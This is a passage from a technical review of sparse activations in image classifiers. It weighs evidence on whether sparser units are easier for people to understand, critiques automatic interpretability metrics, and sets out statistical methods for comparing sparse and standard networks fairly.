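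Retraining has limits too. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that accuracy changed little until they allowed fewer than five features per category. As they reduced the total number of features, accuracy declined slowly at first and then steeply, and the point where the decline became steep differed between collections. Kurtz and colleagues' thresholds had a similar limit.

Retraining can also be unstable. For a DenseNet-121 on the North American birds, retraining lowered average accuracy from 72.8% with fixed features to 64.6%. The standard deviation across the five runs was almost 23 points, so at least one run must have scored far below the average. With a pool of 50 features, the same network reached 80.5% and varied little between runs.

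Less is known about how retraining affects interpretability. Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how much the five most important features for a category responded to different places in the picture. On the CUB birds, retraining raised this score from 69.9% to 71.9% in networks with the extra term in the loss, but lowered it from 46.0% to 43.4% in networks without it. Retraining for accuracy alone can therefore make the features overlap slightly more. The networks with the extra term were likely to score higher because the term closely resembles the score.

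They also compared the 50 features of one bird classifier with labels people had given the photographs. Some features matched a colour or a shape, such as a needle-like bill, and others matched no label. In an aircraft classifier, one feature seemed to represent planes with four engines, although it might also represent propellers. They did not test the features with people or compare how easily people could name them before and after retraining.

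The choice between fixed and retrained features also depends on which network someone wants to explain. With fixed features, finding out what a feature responds to also helps explain the original network. Retraining changes the features, so the explanation applies only to the new classifier. This is a serious drawback for someone investigating a network already in use, but not for someone who plans to use the new classifier.

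## Evidence on whether sparser units are easier for people to understand

A loss of accuracy is worth accepting only if people understand the sparser network better, and the evidence that they do is weaker than automatic scores suggest. Scores that count a unit's weak responses usually rise with sparsity, partly because of how researchers calculate them. In the largest human experiment, people understood rarely active units about as well as frequently active ones. None of the human experiments covered here compared a thresholded classifier with an otherwise identical standard one.

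### Why sparsity cannot measure its own benefit

Treating a high share of zeros as a sign of interpretability makes the argument circular, because any rule that adds zeros then succeeds by definition, even one that sets units to zero at random. The Hoyer measure of sparsity has the same weakness. Researchers need a measure that could, in principle, show that a sparser network is harder to understand.

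### What the automatic measures miss

Network Dissection compares each unit with a fixed list of labelled concepts. A unit that responds only to dogs' heads facing left may score poorly because nobody labelled that concept, even if a person would recognise the pattern at once. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) object in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that matching a listed concept is not the same as being interpretable. The list can also favour one network over another. Sun and colleagues' rule may have pushed channels towards whole scenes, which are on the list, so the channels' higher scores could partly reflect a better match with the labels.

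The method also tests only single units, although a network can represent a clear concept as a combination of several. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons were harder to interpret than its principal components, which are combinations of neurons that tend to vary together. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* that testing neurons alone can hide differences between convolutional networks. A sparse network with a higher score may therefore have learned clearer features, or it may have moved existing features from combinations into single units. Moving them would still help someone who inspects units one at a time, but an autoencoder might recover the same features without changing the classifier.

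MonoScore needs no list of concepts, but it depends on the encoder used to measure how similar two pictures are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* reports scores from two encoders. With DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, the neurons in CLIP's last layer averaged 0.01 and the units of an equally wide autoencoder averaged 0.12. With a smaller CLIP model as the encoder, the averages were 0.48 and 0.59. The gain is about 0.11 with both encoders, but in relative terms it is ninefold with DINOv2 and less than a quarter with the smaller CLIP model.

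The best encoder may also differ between layers. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a measure of perceptual similarity to predict people's answers about the units of a ResNet-50. The predictions were moderately good for early layers but worse for later ones, where units tend to respond to whole objects.

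Removing weak responses with a threshold can also raise MonoScore a great deal. Suppose a unit's rescaled activation is 1.0 for 10 pictures of dogs and 0.5 for 990 unrelated pictures. If the similarity is 0.9 between dogs and 0 for every other pair, the score is 0.0003, because unrelated pairs far outnumber pairs of dogs. Setting the 990 weaker activations to zero raises the score to 0.9. A person who looked at the ten pictures that activate the unit most would see the same ten dogs before and after the change.

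This may explain why CLIP's own neurons all scored almost the same with DINOv2 (the standard deviation in the last layer was only 0.0002). If their activations are both positive and negative, rescaling puts most pictures near the middle of the range. The score is then close to the average similarity of all the pictures, whatever the most strongly activating ones show.

Pach and colleagues checked MonoScore against people's judgments, but their 71 participants saw only the 16 pictures that activated each unit most strongly. The study therefore supports MonoScore as a measure of how coherent those pictures are, but not as a measure of the weaker responses. People agreed with the score on only 56% of pairs of units whose scores differed by less than 0.1, and on over 90% of pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.5.

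Class purity depends on how a dataset defines its categories. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds but no general category for dogs. A unit that responded equally to every breed would have a purity below 1%, even though people could easily identify it as a dog detector. A unit that responded to a watermark found only on photographs of one breed could reach 100%.

The size of extracted rules is the least direct of these measures, because a short rule helps only if people can tell what its conditions mean. For example, the rule "if channel 7 is active, the answer is highway" adds little to the network's answer if channel 7 responds to a mixture of asphalt, sky and camera angle that people can't name.

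### Whether more sparsity raises the scores

Autoencoders allow a fairly clean test because researchers can change the number of active units and keep everything else the same. Pach and colleagues did this with autoencoders trained on CLIP's last layer. The average MonoScore was 0.07 with 50 active units, 0.16 with 20 and 0.37 with one. But the autoencoder with one active unit reproduced only 31% of the variation in CLIP's activations, compared with 75% for the one with 50.

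Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, tested whether an extra penalty could raise the scores without changing k. They tried two penalties on the activations that enter the top-k rule:

- An L1 penalty on the activations that the rule will discard. If k is 2 and the activations are 5, 4, 3 and 0.1, the output is 5, 4, 0, 0 in any case, but the penalty pushes the 3 and the 0.1 towards zero.
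- A penalty on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). This is the square root of Kurtz and colleagues' squared Hoyer penalty, and it concentrates activity in fewer units.

They trained autoencoders with 8,192 units on the outputs of three vision models, with three random starts per setting. The table gives the ImageNet results for two of the models:

| Model | k | MonoScore, no penalty | MonoScore, penalty on discarded activations | MonoScore, ratio penalty | Class purity, no penalty |
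|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32 | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 22.0% |
| CLIP | 64 | 0.464 | 0.505 | 0.483 | 15.0% |
| CLIP | 128 | 0.424 | 0.444 | 0.432 | 10.3% |
| Supervised transformer | 32 | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 24.4% |
| Supervised transformer | 64 | 0.239 | 0.309 | 0.289 | 12.7% |
| Supervised transformer | 128 | 0.155 | 0.193 | 0.164 | 6.5% |

Both scores are higher when fewer units are active, but for class purity much of this is arithmetic. The test pictures include only 50 from each category. With 32 active units per picture, the average unit is active for about 195 of the 50,000 pictures, so its purity cannot exceed 50/195, or 26%. With 128 active units, the average unit is active for 781 pictures, and the limit is 6.4%. The supervised transformer's purities of 24.4% and 6.5% are very close to these limits. (Units that are active less often have higher limits, so an average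 over all units can exceed them.)

Comparing the penalties at the same k avoids most of this problem. In every setting, the penalty on discarded activations raised MonoScore more than the ratio penalty did, although it hardly changed the activations that the rule kept. The ratio penalty concentrated activity much more strongly, so its lower scores suggest that concentrated activity does not automatically make units clearer. The penalty on discarded activations may work because it trains each unit to stay near zero unless that unit is among the strongest, so fewer borderline pictures activate it. In the examples that Jacquier and colleagues inspected, even the pictures that activated a unit most weakly matched its main concept.

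The improvement did not reduce accuracy in one test. A simple classifier trained on the CLIP autoencoder's units at k = 64 reached about 82% on ImageNet with either penalty or with neither. But CLIP itself stayed fixed, so this does not show how accurate a classifier would be if it were itself trained under the same penalty.

It is also uncertain whether people would notice the improvement. Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty to maximise MonoScore, and they measured similarity with the same model whose outputs the autoencoder had learned to reproduce. Most gains were below 0.1, a range in which Pach and colleagues' participants agreed with the score only slightly more often than chance. A small average gain could still include large gains for some units, but this was not tested with people.

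### Picking the picture that activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) directly tested how well people understand individual units, using a task that Borowski and colleagues had introduced. For each unit, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new pictures, one from each extreme, activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

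The study covered 767 units from nine ImageNet models, including GoogLeNet, two widths of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. About 30 people judged each unit, and 76,000 answers passed the quality checks. People were right about 80% of the time, with little difference between models. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no clear relation to how well people understood their units from real pictures.

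Zimmermann and colleagues then checked whether a unit's sparsity predicted its human score. They measured the share of its activation map that would be zero after ReLU, averaged over pictures, and the share of pictures for which the whole map would be zero. Neither measure was strongly related to people's answers. This is the most direct evidence against assuming that a rarely active unit is easier to understand.

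This result is weaker evidence against thresholding. None of the nine models was trained or altered to have sparser activations, so the result concerns sparsity that arose by itself. The study also compared different units with each other, and raising one unit's threshold could make that unit clearer even if rarely active units are no clearer on average. Most importantly, the task used pictures from the two extremes of a unit's responses, so it didn't test the weaker positive responses that thresholding removes.

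People understood those in-between responses poorly. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP version, using new pictures from less extreme parts of each unit's activation range. People's accuracy fell sharply even when the strongly activating picture came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top. They had learned what activated the unit most, but not how it behaved in general. A threshold might reduce this drop in accuracy by setting the responses that people fail to predict to zero, so the harder task is a better test of thresholding than the easy one.

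### An automatic version of the task

In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that matches each new picture to the example pictures it most resembles. Its scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with people's scores, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. The program also predicted which units people would find easy or hard to understand, and a new experiment with 236 people confirmed the predictions.

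They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate models tended to have less interpretable units (correlation −0.54). A similar pattern appeared during the training of a single ResNet-50, whose average score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a sparse network that trained badly could have clearer units simply because it had learned less.

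The same program found no systematic difference between the original units of a vision model and those of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. This result may differ from the large gains in MonoScore because the program uses only the pictures at the extremes, while MonoScore uses all of them. Autoencoders may therefore remove many weak, unrelated responses without making the strongest ones much more coherent. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel describe their autoencoder test as exploratory, so this explanation needs more evidence.

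### Pointing at features and describing them

Colin and colleagues found a flaw in the picture-choosing task. People can often answer by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating pictures all show corn and one of the two new pictures does too, the other must be correct.

To measure how well people score without useful examples, the researchers replaced the strongly activating pictures with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have been right 50% of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. Subtracting these baselines from the original scores of 83% and 80% puts the transformer ahead, by about 26 points to 23. But as a share of the possible improvement over the baseline, the two are almost equal, at about 57%. It is therefore uncertain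 whether the ranking reverses, but raw scores from different networks are clearly not comparable.

This flaw could also disadvantage thresholded networks. A standard unit's most negative activations may come from similar pictures, such as the corn, which give people a clue. A thresholded unit outputs exactly zero for many pictures, so its weakly activating examples would be an arbitrary selection from them, and people would lose that clue even if the unit were just as easy to understand.

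Colin and colleagues replaced the task with two others and tested six vision transformers. On each model, they trained an autoencoder with 38 active features per image patch. For each of 559 pictures, they selected the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, for a total of 545 to 1,305 different features per model. Participants saw a synthetic image, nine pictures that strongly activated the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new picture or described it in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

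The pointing score depends on how active the feature is at the clicked position. If $p$ is the share of the picture where it is less active, and $p_\mu$ is the share where it is below its average, then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, if activity is below average in 70% of the picture, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75. For the descriptions, separate models measured plausibility (how well the words match the pictures) and agreement (how similar different people's descriptions are). The table gives the pointing scores as percentages:

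| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The last four are foundation models, which learn from very large collections of pictures for use in many tasks. All four were harder to understand than the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although the model had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement. A few convincing pictures can therefore make a feature seem clearer than it is, so the hand-picked examples in many studies of sparse networks may be misleading.

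Accuracy on ImageNet had a correlation of −0.48 with pointing, −0.60 with plausibility and −0.48 with agreement. None of these correlations is statistically significant, and Colin and colleagues conclude that accuracy and interpretability are largely unrelated. That conclusion is too strong, because with only six models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be significant. The results are compatible with no relation, but also with the moderate negative correlation found across 835 models. Neither study shows that making a particular network more interpretable would reduce its accuracy, because the models also differ in design and training data.

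The experiment could not test activation sparsity because every autoencoder had the same number of active features per patch. But people understood models better when the models' features were active in small, confined regions. This locality correlated with pointing (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The pointing formula is unlikely to have caused the correlation with pointing, because random clicks score lower when a feature is confined to a small region.

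Locality, meaning that a feature is active in only a small part of a picture, is a different kind of sparsity from being active for few pictures. A local feature could still be active in every picture. Li and colleagues' top-k rule limits where each channel is active, so it seems more likely to increase locality than a rule that switches off whole channels. But results from six models cannot establish that locality caused the better scores, and a network forced to be local might not show the same benefit.

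### The missing comparison between twins

To isolate the effect of thresholding, researchers would have to show people units from a thresholded classifier and from the same architecture trained without the threshold. None of the human experiments described so far made that comparison, though such a study may exist. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues came closest. Their volunteers rated an autoencoder's concepts above the classifier's own channels, but they had added the autoencoder to an already trained network. Wong and colleagues' participants predicted decisions better with a sparse final layer, but that layer left the activations unchanged.

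*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares more closely matched models, though they are language models and the test involved no human participants. One was trained with a top-k rule and the other was a dense model of the same width, so a difference in the number of neurons cannot explain the results. On an automatic test of 100 neurons, in which guessing scores 0.5, the sparse model scored 0.866 and the dense one 0.667. This is good evidence that sparse training can make neurons more interpretable by an automatic measure, but image channels may not behave like neurons that process text.

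## How to compare a sparse classifier fairly with a standard one

Two ResNet-50s with no added sparsity can differ in ImageNet accuracy by 5 points solely because they were trained differently. Most studies of sparse classifiers report smaller losses than that, so a badly chosen baseline can hide a real loss or create a false one. The choice of test images, random variation between training runs and the choice of which setting to report can each shift a result by a few tenths of a point, which matters when the claim is that sparsity barely reduces accuracy.

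### Training the baseline

Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) found in *ResNet strikes back* that papers had reported ImageNet accuracies from 75.2% to 79.5% for ResNet-50. They reached 80.4% themselves by improving only the training procedure. The pretrained network in the PyTorch library, a common baseline, has an accuracy of 76.1%. Suppose a sparse ResNet-50 trained with the better procedure reaches 78%. It would beat the PyTorch network by about 2 points but be 2.4 points worse than a standard network with the same training.

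Training both networks with the same procedure may be unfair, because the procedure may suit one of them better. In Wightman and colleagues' experiments, a procedure with 600 passes through the images gave the best ResNet-50, but a vision transformer did better with the 300-pass version. Stronger measures against overfitting raised their ResNet-152's accuracy from 81.8% to 82.4%. Sparse networks can also need changes to training. Xiao and colleagues had to lower the share of active units gradually to reach 10%. If a sparse network uses settings chosen for a standard one, part of its loss in accuracy may come from poor tuning.

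Comparisons probably favor the sparse network more often than the standard one, since researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. A reasonable remedy is to give both networks the same number of training passes and trial settings, then compare them at their best settings. If the sparse network starts from a trained one, the standard network should get the same extra passes with the penalty or threshold switched off. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues did this for their MonoLoss penalty by including a setting of λ = 0.

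Taking a baseline from another publication is riskier. Sun and colleagues list a standard ResNet-50 with 54.74% top-1 and 85.08% top-5 accuracy on Places365, against 55.00% top-1 for their sparse version. CSAILVision's *The Places365-CNNs for Scene Classification* (2016), the page for the dataset's own trained networks, lists the same two figures for versions of ResNet-152, a much deeper network. It lists 55.18% top-1 for ResNet-50. Sun and colleagues may have used the wrong network's figures as their baseline. Compared with CSAILVision's ResNet-50, their sparse network would be 0.18 points worse instead of 0.26 points better, though the comparison is inexact because CSAILVision used a slightly different version of ResNet-50. This doubt affects only a side result, since the main experiments used ResNet-18.

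### Matching by width and by performance

Researchers also have to decide how large the standard network should be. A sparse network often has extra units to make up for the ones it sets to zero, and it may still be less accurate than a standard network of the same size. The extra units and the lower accuracy could each affect how interpretable its units are.

*Sparse Transformer* deals with this by using more than one baseline. The sparse model is a small language model trained on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which a top-k rule keeps 8 active at a time. To score a neuron, a separate language model describes what the passages that activate it have in common. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new passages into those that activate the neuron and those that do not. The score is the share it sorts correctly, averaged over 100 neurons:

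| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |

The sparse model scores 0.26 higher than the dense model with the same loss (error in predicting the next word), but it also has eight times as many neurons per layer. Widening the dense model to match raised its score by only 0.06, so the extra neurons could account for that much of the gap. The other 0.20 is the difference between the sparse model and the widened dense model, which differ only in the top-k rule.

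In the equal-width comparison, the wide dense model also predicts text better than the sparse one, so its neurons might be harder to describe because it has learned more. But the neurons of the dense model with the same loss as the sparse one score even lower than the wide model's, so weaker performance does not explain the sparse model's higher score.

The same experiment shows what sparsity cost. A dense model with an eighth of the neurons predicted text as well as the sparse one, so the sparse model needed far more width to make up for its silent neurons. Across 35 models with different widths and sparsity levels, the loss approximately followed

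$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where M is the width as a multiple of 256 neurons and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 without a higher loss requires about 2.3 times the width. Sparsity is therefore nearly free if extra width is free, but not if the size of the network is fixed. All 35 models used the same random seed (the number that determines a run's random choices), so the results do not show how much they would vary if someone trained the models again.

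Image studies need to compare a sparse classifier with two standard networks, one of equal accuracy and one of equal width. The equal-accuracy comparison matters because Zimmermann and colleagues' results suggest that a network can have clearer units simply because it has learned less. Researchers could match accuracy by making the standard network narrower or stopping its training early. The equal-width comparison matters because extra units may let a network separate its features without any sparsity rule.

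### Testing both networks on the same images

Even a well-chosen baseline has an uncertain accuracy, because a different set of test images would give a slightly different result. If a network classifies a share p of n images correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling error, is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues report 80.34% accuracy for their ResNet-50 without the penalty, on the 50,000 ImageNet images normally used for testing. The standard error of that figure is 0.18 points. If the network with the penalty had been tested on a different 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies would be about 0.25 points.

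Testing both networks on the same images allows a more precise comparison. Most images are easy enough for both networks or too hard for both, and these don't affect the difference. Only the disagreements matter. If b images are correct only for the sparse network and c only for the standard one, then

$$\text{difference}=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

With the strongest MonoLoss penalty, accuracy was 80.93%, a gain of 0.59 points, or 295 images, over the network trained without it. If only one of the two networks is correct on about 4,000 images (2,148 with the penalty and 1,853 without it), the standard error of the gain is about 63 images, or 0.13 points, and the gain is more than four times as large. Even with 8,000 such images, the gain would be over three standard errors. The choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

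Smaller test sets give much weaker evidence. The largest gain from the same penalty for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 points, or 17 of 10,000 images. If the networks disagreed on 100 images, the standard error would be 10 images. The gain would then be 1.7 standard errors, which could easily be chance, especially since it came from the best of four settings.

Researchers would have to publish each network's answer for every test image, or at least the number of images on which the networks disagree, because the two overall accuracies alone are not enough for this calculation.

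### Variation between training runs

The paired calculation compares two particular trained networks. It doesn't show whether retraining them would produce the same difference, because training involves random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the images. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that the variation from these choices can change the ranking of models, especially on modest-sized benchmarks.

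For standard networks on ImageNet, accuracy varies fairly little between seeds. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) also found about 0.1 points across 50 seeds, but the best and worst runs were about 0.5 points apart. Those runs all started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so even a small amount of randomness can change accuracy noticeably.

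Much of this variation may depend on the test images. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), seeds that do unusually well on one set of test images do no better than average on another. Networks from different seeds seem to be about equally good overall but make different mistakes. Wightman and colleagues' results fit this account. On ImageNet-V2, which has 10,000 newer photographs, the standard deviation was 0.23 points. If the variation came from the limited number of test images, it should be about √5, or 2.2, times larger on a set one-fifth the size, which is close to what they found.

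The accuracy of sparse networks may vary more between training runs than that of standard ones. When Norrenbrock and colleagues retrained a DenseNet with few features per category, its accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 23 points. It is therefore not safe to assume that a new sparse method will match the 0.1-point standard deviation of an ordinary ResNet-50, and both networks need several runs.

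### Reporting the best of several settings

The best of several results is usually partly due to luck. If four settings have the same true accuracy as the baseline and each result varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best of the four results will on average be about 0.1 points above that accuracy. With 20 settings, it will be almost 0.2 points above.

This bias alone is too small to explain MonoLoss's gain of 0.59 points. The best of four settings with no real effect would beat a single baseline run by that much as often as one time in 20 only if the standard deviation between runs were about 0.2 points, twice the value measured for standard networks. The other four ResNet-50 results on ImageNet, including the baseline, are within 0.09 points of each other, which doesn't suggest that much variation. But one run per setting isn't enough to rule it out. A few more runs at λ =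 0 and λ = 0.10 would show whether the gain is real.

A researcher can avoid the bias by choosing the setting on one group of images and measuring accuracy on another. On ImageNet, they could set aside some of the training images for choosing the threshold, penalty strength or value of k, and then use the usual 50,000 images only once, for the final comparison. The baseline's settings need to be chosen the same way.

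### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no loss"

A statistical test usually checks whether the data rule out a difference of exactly zero. With few images or runs, the data may rule out neither zero nor a large loss of accuracy. A study can therefore find "no significant difference" just because it is too small.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compares two versions of an image classifier, which averaged 85.13% and 85.17% over three seeds. The difference was 0.03 points, but its 95% interval ran from a loss of 1.79 points to a gain of 1.72. The paper rightly concludes that this does not establish equal performance.

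To show that sparsity costs little, researchers can use a non-inferiority test. They first choose a margin, the largest loss they would be willing to ignore. After the experiment, they calculate an upper bound on the loss:

$$\text{upper bound}=\text{measured loss}+1.645\times\mathrm{SE}.$$

If the true loss were above the margin, the bound would fall below the margin at most 5% of the time. A bound below the margin is therefore good evidence that any loss is small enough to ignore. The factor 1.645 applies to large samples and must be larger when the standard error is estimated from only a few runs. A related method, equivalence testing, also sets a limit on gains, but a gain in accuracy is no reason to reject a sparse network.

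The margin depends on what the classifier is for, so no formula can set it. For a general comparison on ImageNet, 0.5 points seems a sensible maximum. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* notes that computer vision researchers widely treat a difference of that size as significant, so they could hardly ignore a larger loss. Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one that the sparse network meets.

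Sun and colleagues' main result shows how much depends on the number of test images. With K = 5, their ResNet-18 had 53.60% accuracy on Places365, compared with 53.69% for the standard network. They call this validation accuracy but also mention about 1,000 test images per category, so it isn't certain which images they used. TensorFlow's copy of the dataset has 36,500 validation images and 328,500 test images. (Its description gives 50 validation images per category, but 36,500 works out at 100.)

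On 36,500 images, each accuracy has a standard error of 0.26 points. Without pairing the two networks' results image by image, the standard error of the difference is 0.37 points. The measured loss is only 0.09 points, but its upper bound is 0.09 + 1.645 × 0.37 = 0.70 points, which exceeds a 0.5-point margin. On 328,500 images, the bound would be 0.29 points, which is within the margin. Pairing might also be enough, since the bound would fall below 0.5 points if the two networks disagreed on fewer than about 8,300 of the 36,500 images.

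Neither bound accounts for variation between training runs. The five sparse networks with K from 5 to 100 average 53.70%, almost exactly the standard network's accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring, because chance is unlikely to have raised all five results by much. But there is only one standard ResNet-18, and if chance lowered its accuracy, all five comparisons are too favourable to sparsity.

### How many runs are enough

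Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that two or three runs can establish little. An earlier study by Knopov compared two training methods with two runs each. Their scores differed by less than 0.006 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well a model separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 still could not establish that the methods were equivalent. Knopov and Shvai calculated that an experiment with two runs per method had only about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence. Even if the methods were exactly equal, a study would need 12 runs of each for an 80% chance.

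The number of runs depends on how much the results vary. Suppose a researcher trains R pairs of networks, one sparse and one standard in each, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of s. If there is truly no loss, an 80% chance of meeting a margin δ requires roughly

$$R\approx\left(\frac{(1.645+0.84)\,s}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

The interval in the three-seed experiment above implies that s is about 0.7 points, so meeting a margin of 0.5 points would take about 13 pairs. If both networks varied as little as Wightman and colleagues' ResNet-50, s would be about 0.14 points, and the formula would give about 3 pairs even for a margin of 0.2 points. The formula underestimates how many pairs are needed when the number is this small, so 5 or 6 would be safer.

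*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating s from a pilot experiment with about ten seeds. A pilot can underestimate the variation by chance, making the main experiment too small. Knopov and Shvai found that using a cautious upper estimate from the pilot substantially reduces this problem.

Ten ImageNet runs take a lot of computing time. Wightman and colleagues' best procedure takes 110 hours on four graphics processors, but their 100-pass version takes 15 hours and still reaches 78.1% accuracy. Several pairs of networks trained with the shorter procedure would usually tell us more about how sparsity affects accuracy than one pair trained with the longer one. Sparsity might reduce accuracy by a different amount in a better-trained network, so a final pair trained with the longer procedure would be a useful check.

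More runs can't fully make up for a small or unusual test set. If the sparse method happens to suit the test images, every run will benefit, and the average accuracy will look precise but be too high. Knopov and Shvai therefore distinguish a claim about one fixed set of test images from a claim about all images of that kind. The broader claim has to account for the choice of images as well as the variation between runs.

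### Comparing whole trade-off curves

The calculations so far apply to one sparse setting. But most sparse methods have a threshold, penalty or value of k that trades accuracy against interpretability, so the result at a single setting can misrepresent the method. A curve over many settings, like the one Parchami-Araghi and colleagues drew for different numbers of active concepts, shows how much accuracy the classifier loses at each one.

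Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, provide an example of the difference. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first decide which concepts from a fixed list are present in a picture and then use only those to classify it. For photographs of 200 bird species, the list had 312 attributes, such as a black wing. Two ways of training the model to use few concepts gave these results, each at the threshold that maximised the paper's combined score:

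| Method | Accuracy | Concepts inactive | Active concepts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 penalty | 73.5% | 82.1% | 33.1% |
| Bernoulli | 69.6% | 96.2% | 52.7% |

Compared with the ℓ0 penalty, the Bernoulli method is 3.9 points less accurate and its concepts are much more reliable, but it also leaves only about 12 concepts active per picture instead of about 56. The paper's curves show that the methods have similar accuracy when they are equally sparse, and that every method's active concepts become more reliable as sparsity increases. The choice of threshold therefore probably accounts for most of the difference in accuracy and some of the difference in reliability.

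Standard networks should have a curve as well. A researcher could train standard networks of several widths, or save one at several points in training, and plot the accuracy and interpretability of each. If the sparse networks have clearer units than standard networks at every level of accuracy, sparsity makes units clearer than lower accuracy alone would. If the two curves coincide, the sparse networks' clearer units may just reflect their lower accuracy. Both curves should use a measure of interpretability that does not count zero activations.

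### What a combined score hides

Panousis and Marcos argue that curves can hide serious failures. A model may be accurate and very sparse, and so look good on an accuracy–sparsity curve, while most of its active concepts are wrong. They propose a single score, Clarity, which combines sparsity S (the share of concepts that are inactive), precision P (the share of active concepts that people's labels confirm) and accuracy A:

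$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{1/S+1/P+1/A}.$$

This is the harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one of the three is very low. If precision is close to zero, no amount of sparsity or accuracy can produce a high score. In the middle of the range, however, quite different models can have almost the same score:

| Sparsity | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
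| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Out of 100 concepts, the model in the top row activates 5, and about half of those are wrong. The model in the middle row activates 50, and 45 of those are right. The first would suit someone who wants a short explanation and the second someone who needs a trustworthy one, but the score is nearly the same for both.

The bottom row is more worrying for a study of accuracy, because Clarity is the same as in the top row to two decimal places, even though accuracy is 5 points lower and precision only 2 points higher. A small gain in precision can therefore offset a large loss of accuracy. Panousis and Marcos say that strength in one component cannot fully compensate for weakness in another, which is true when a component fails completely but not in a case like this one.

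They also compared the score with people's judgments. Fifty participants saw the active concepts for 30 pictures each and rated how confident they were that the model had classified the picture correctly. Across the models, average confidence correlated at 0.97 with Clarity and 0.94 with precision alone, so the combined score added little. The ratings measured trust, not understanding, since people can be confident in a model that is wrong. Average confidence was slightly lower for the more accurate models.

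Clarity could still be a useful warning that one component has collapsed. But it requires human labels for every concept in every test picture, and the channels of an ordinary classifier have no such labels. It also cannot replace the separate figures, because readers can calculate Clarity from them but not the reverse.

### Losses in particular categories

Overall accuracy can stay almost level while some categories get much worse. Donteu Djoumessi and colleagues' sparse eye-disease classifier lost about 1 point of overall accuracy but misclassified every severe case. In ImageNet, a threshold might remove the fine differences between two dog breeds without affecting accuracy on airliners.

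ImageNet has only 50 test images per category, which makes it hard to tell whether sparsity hurts particular categories. Suppose two networks are equally good and disagree on 4,000 images, spread evenly over the categories. About 13 of the 1,000 categories would still seem to lose 10 percentage points of accuracy or more under sparsity, purely by chance. A list of the worst-affected categories would therefore contain false alarms even if sparsity did no harm.

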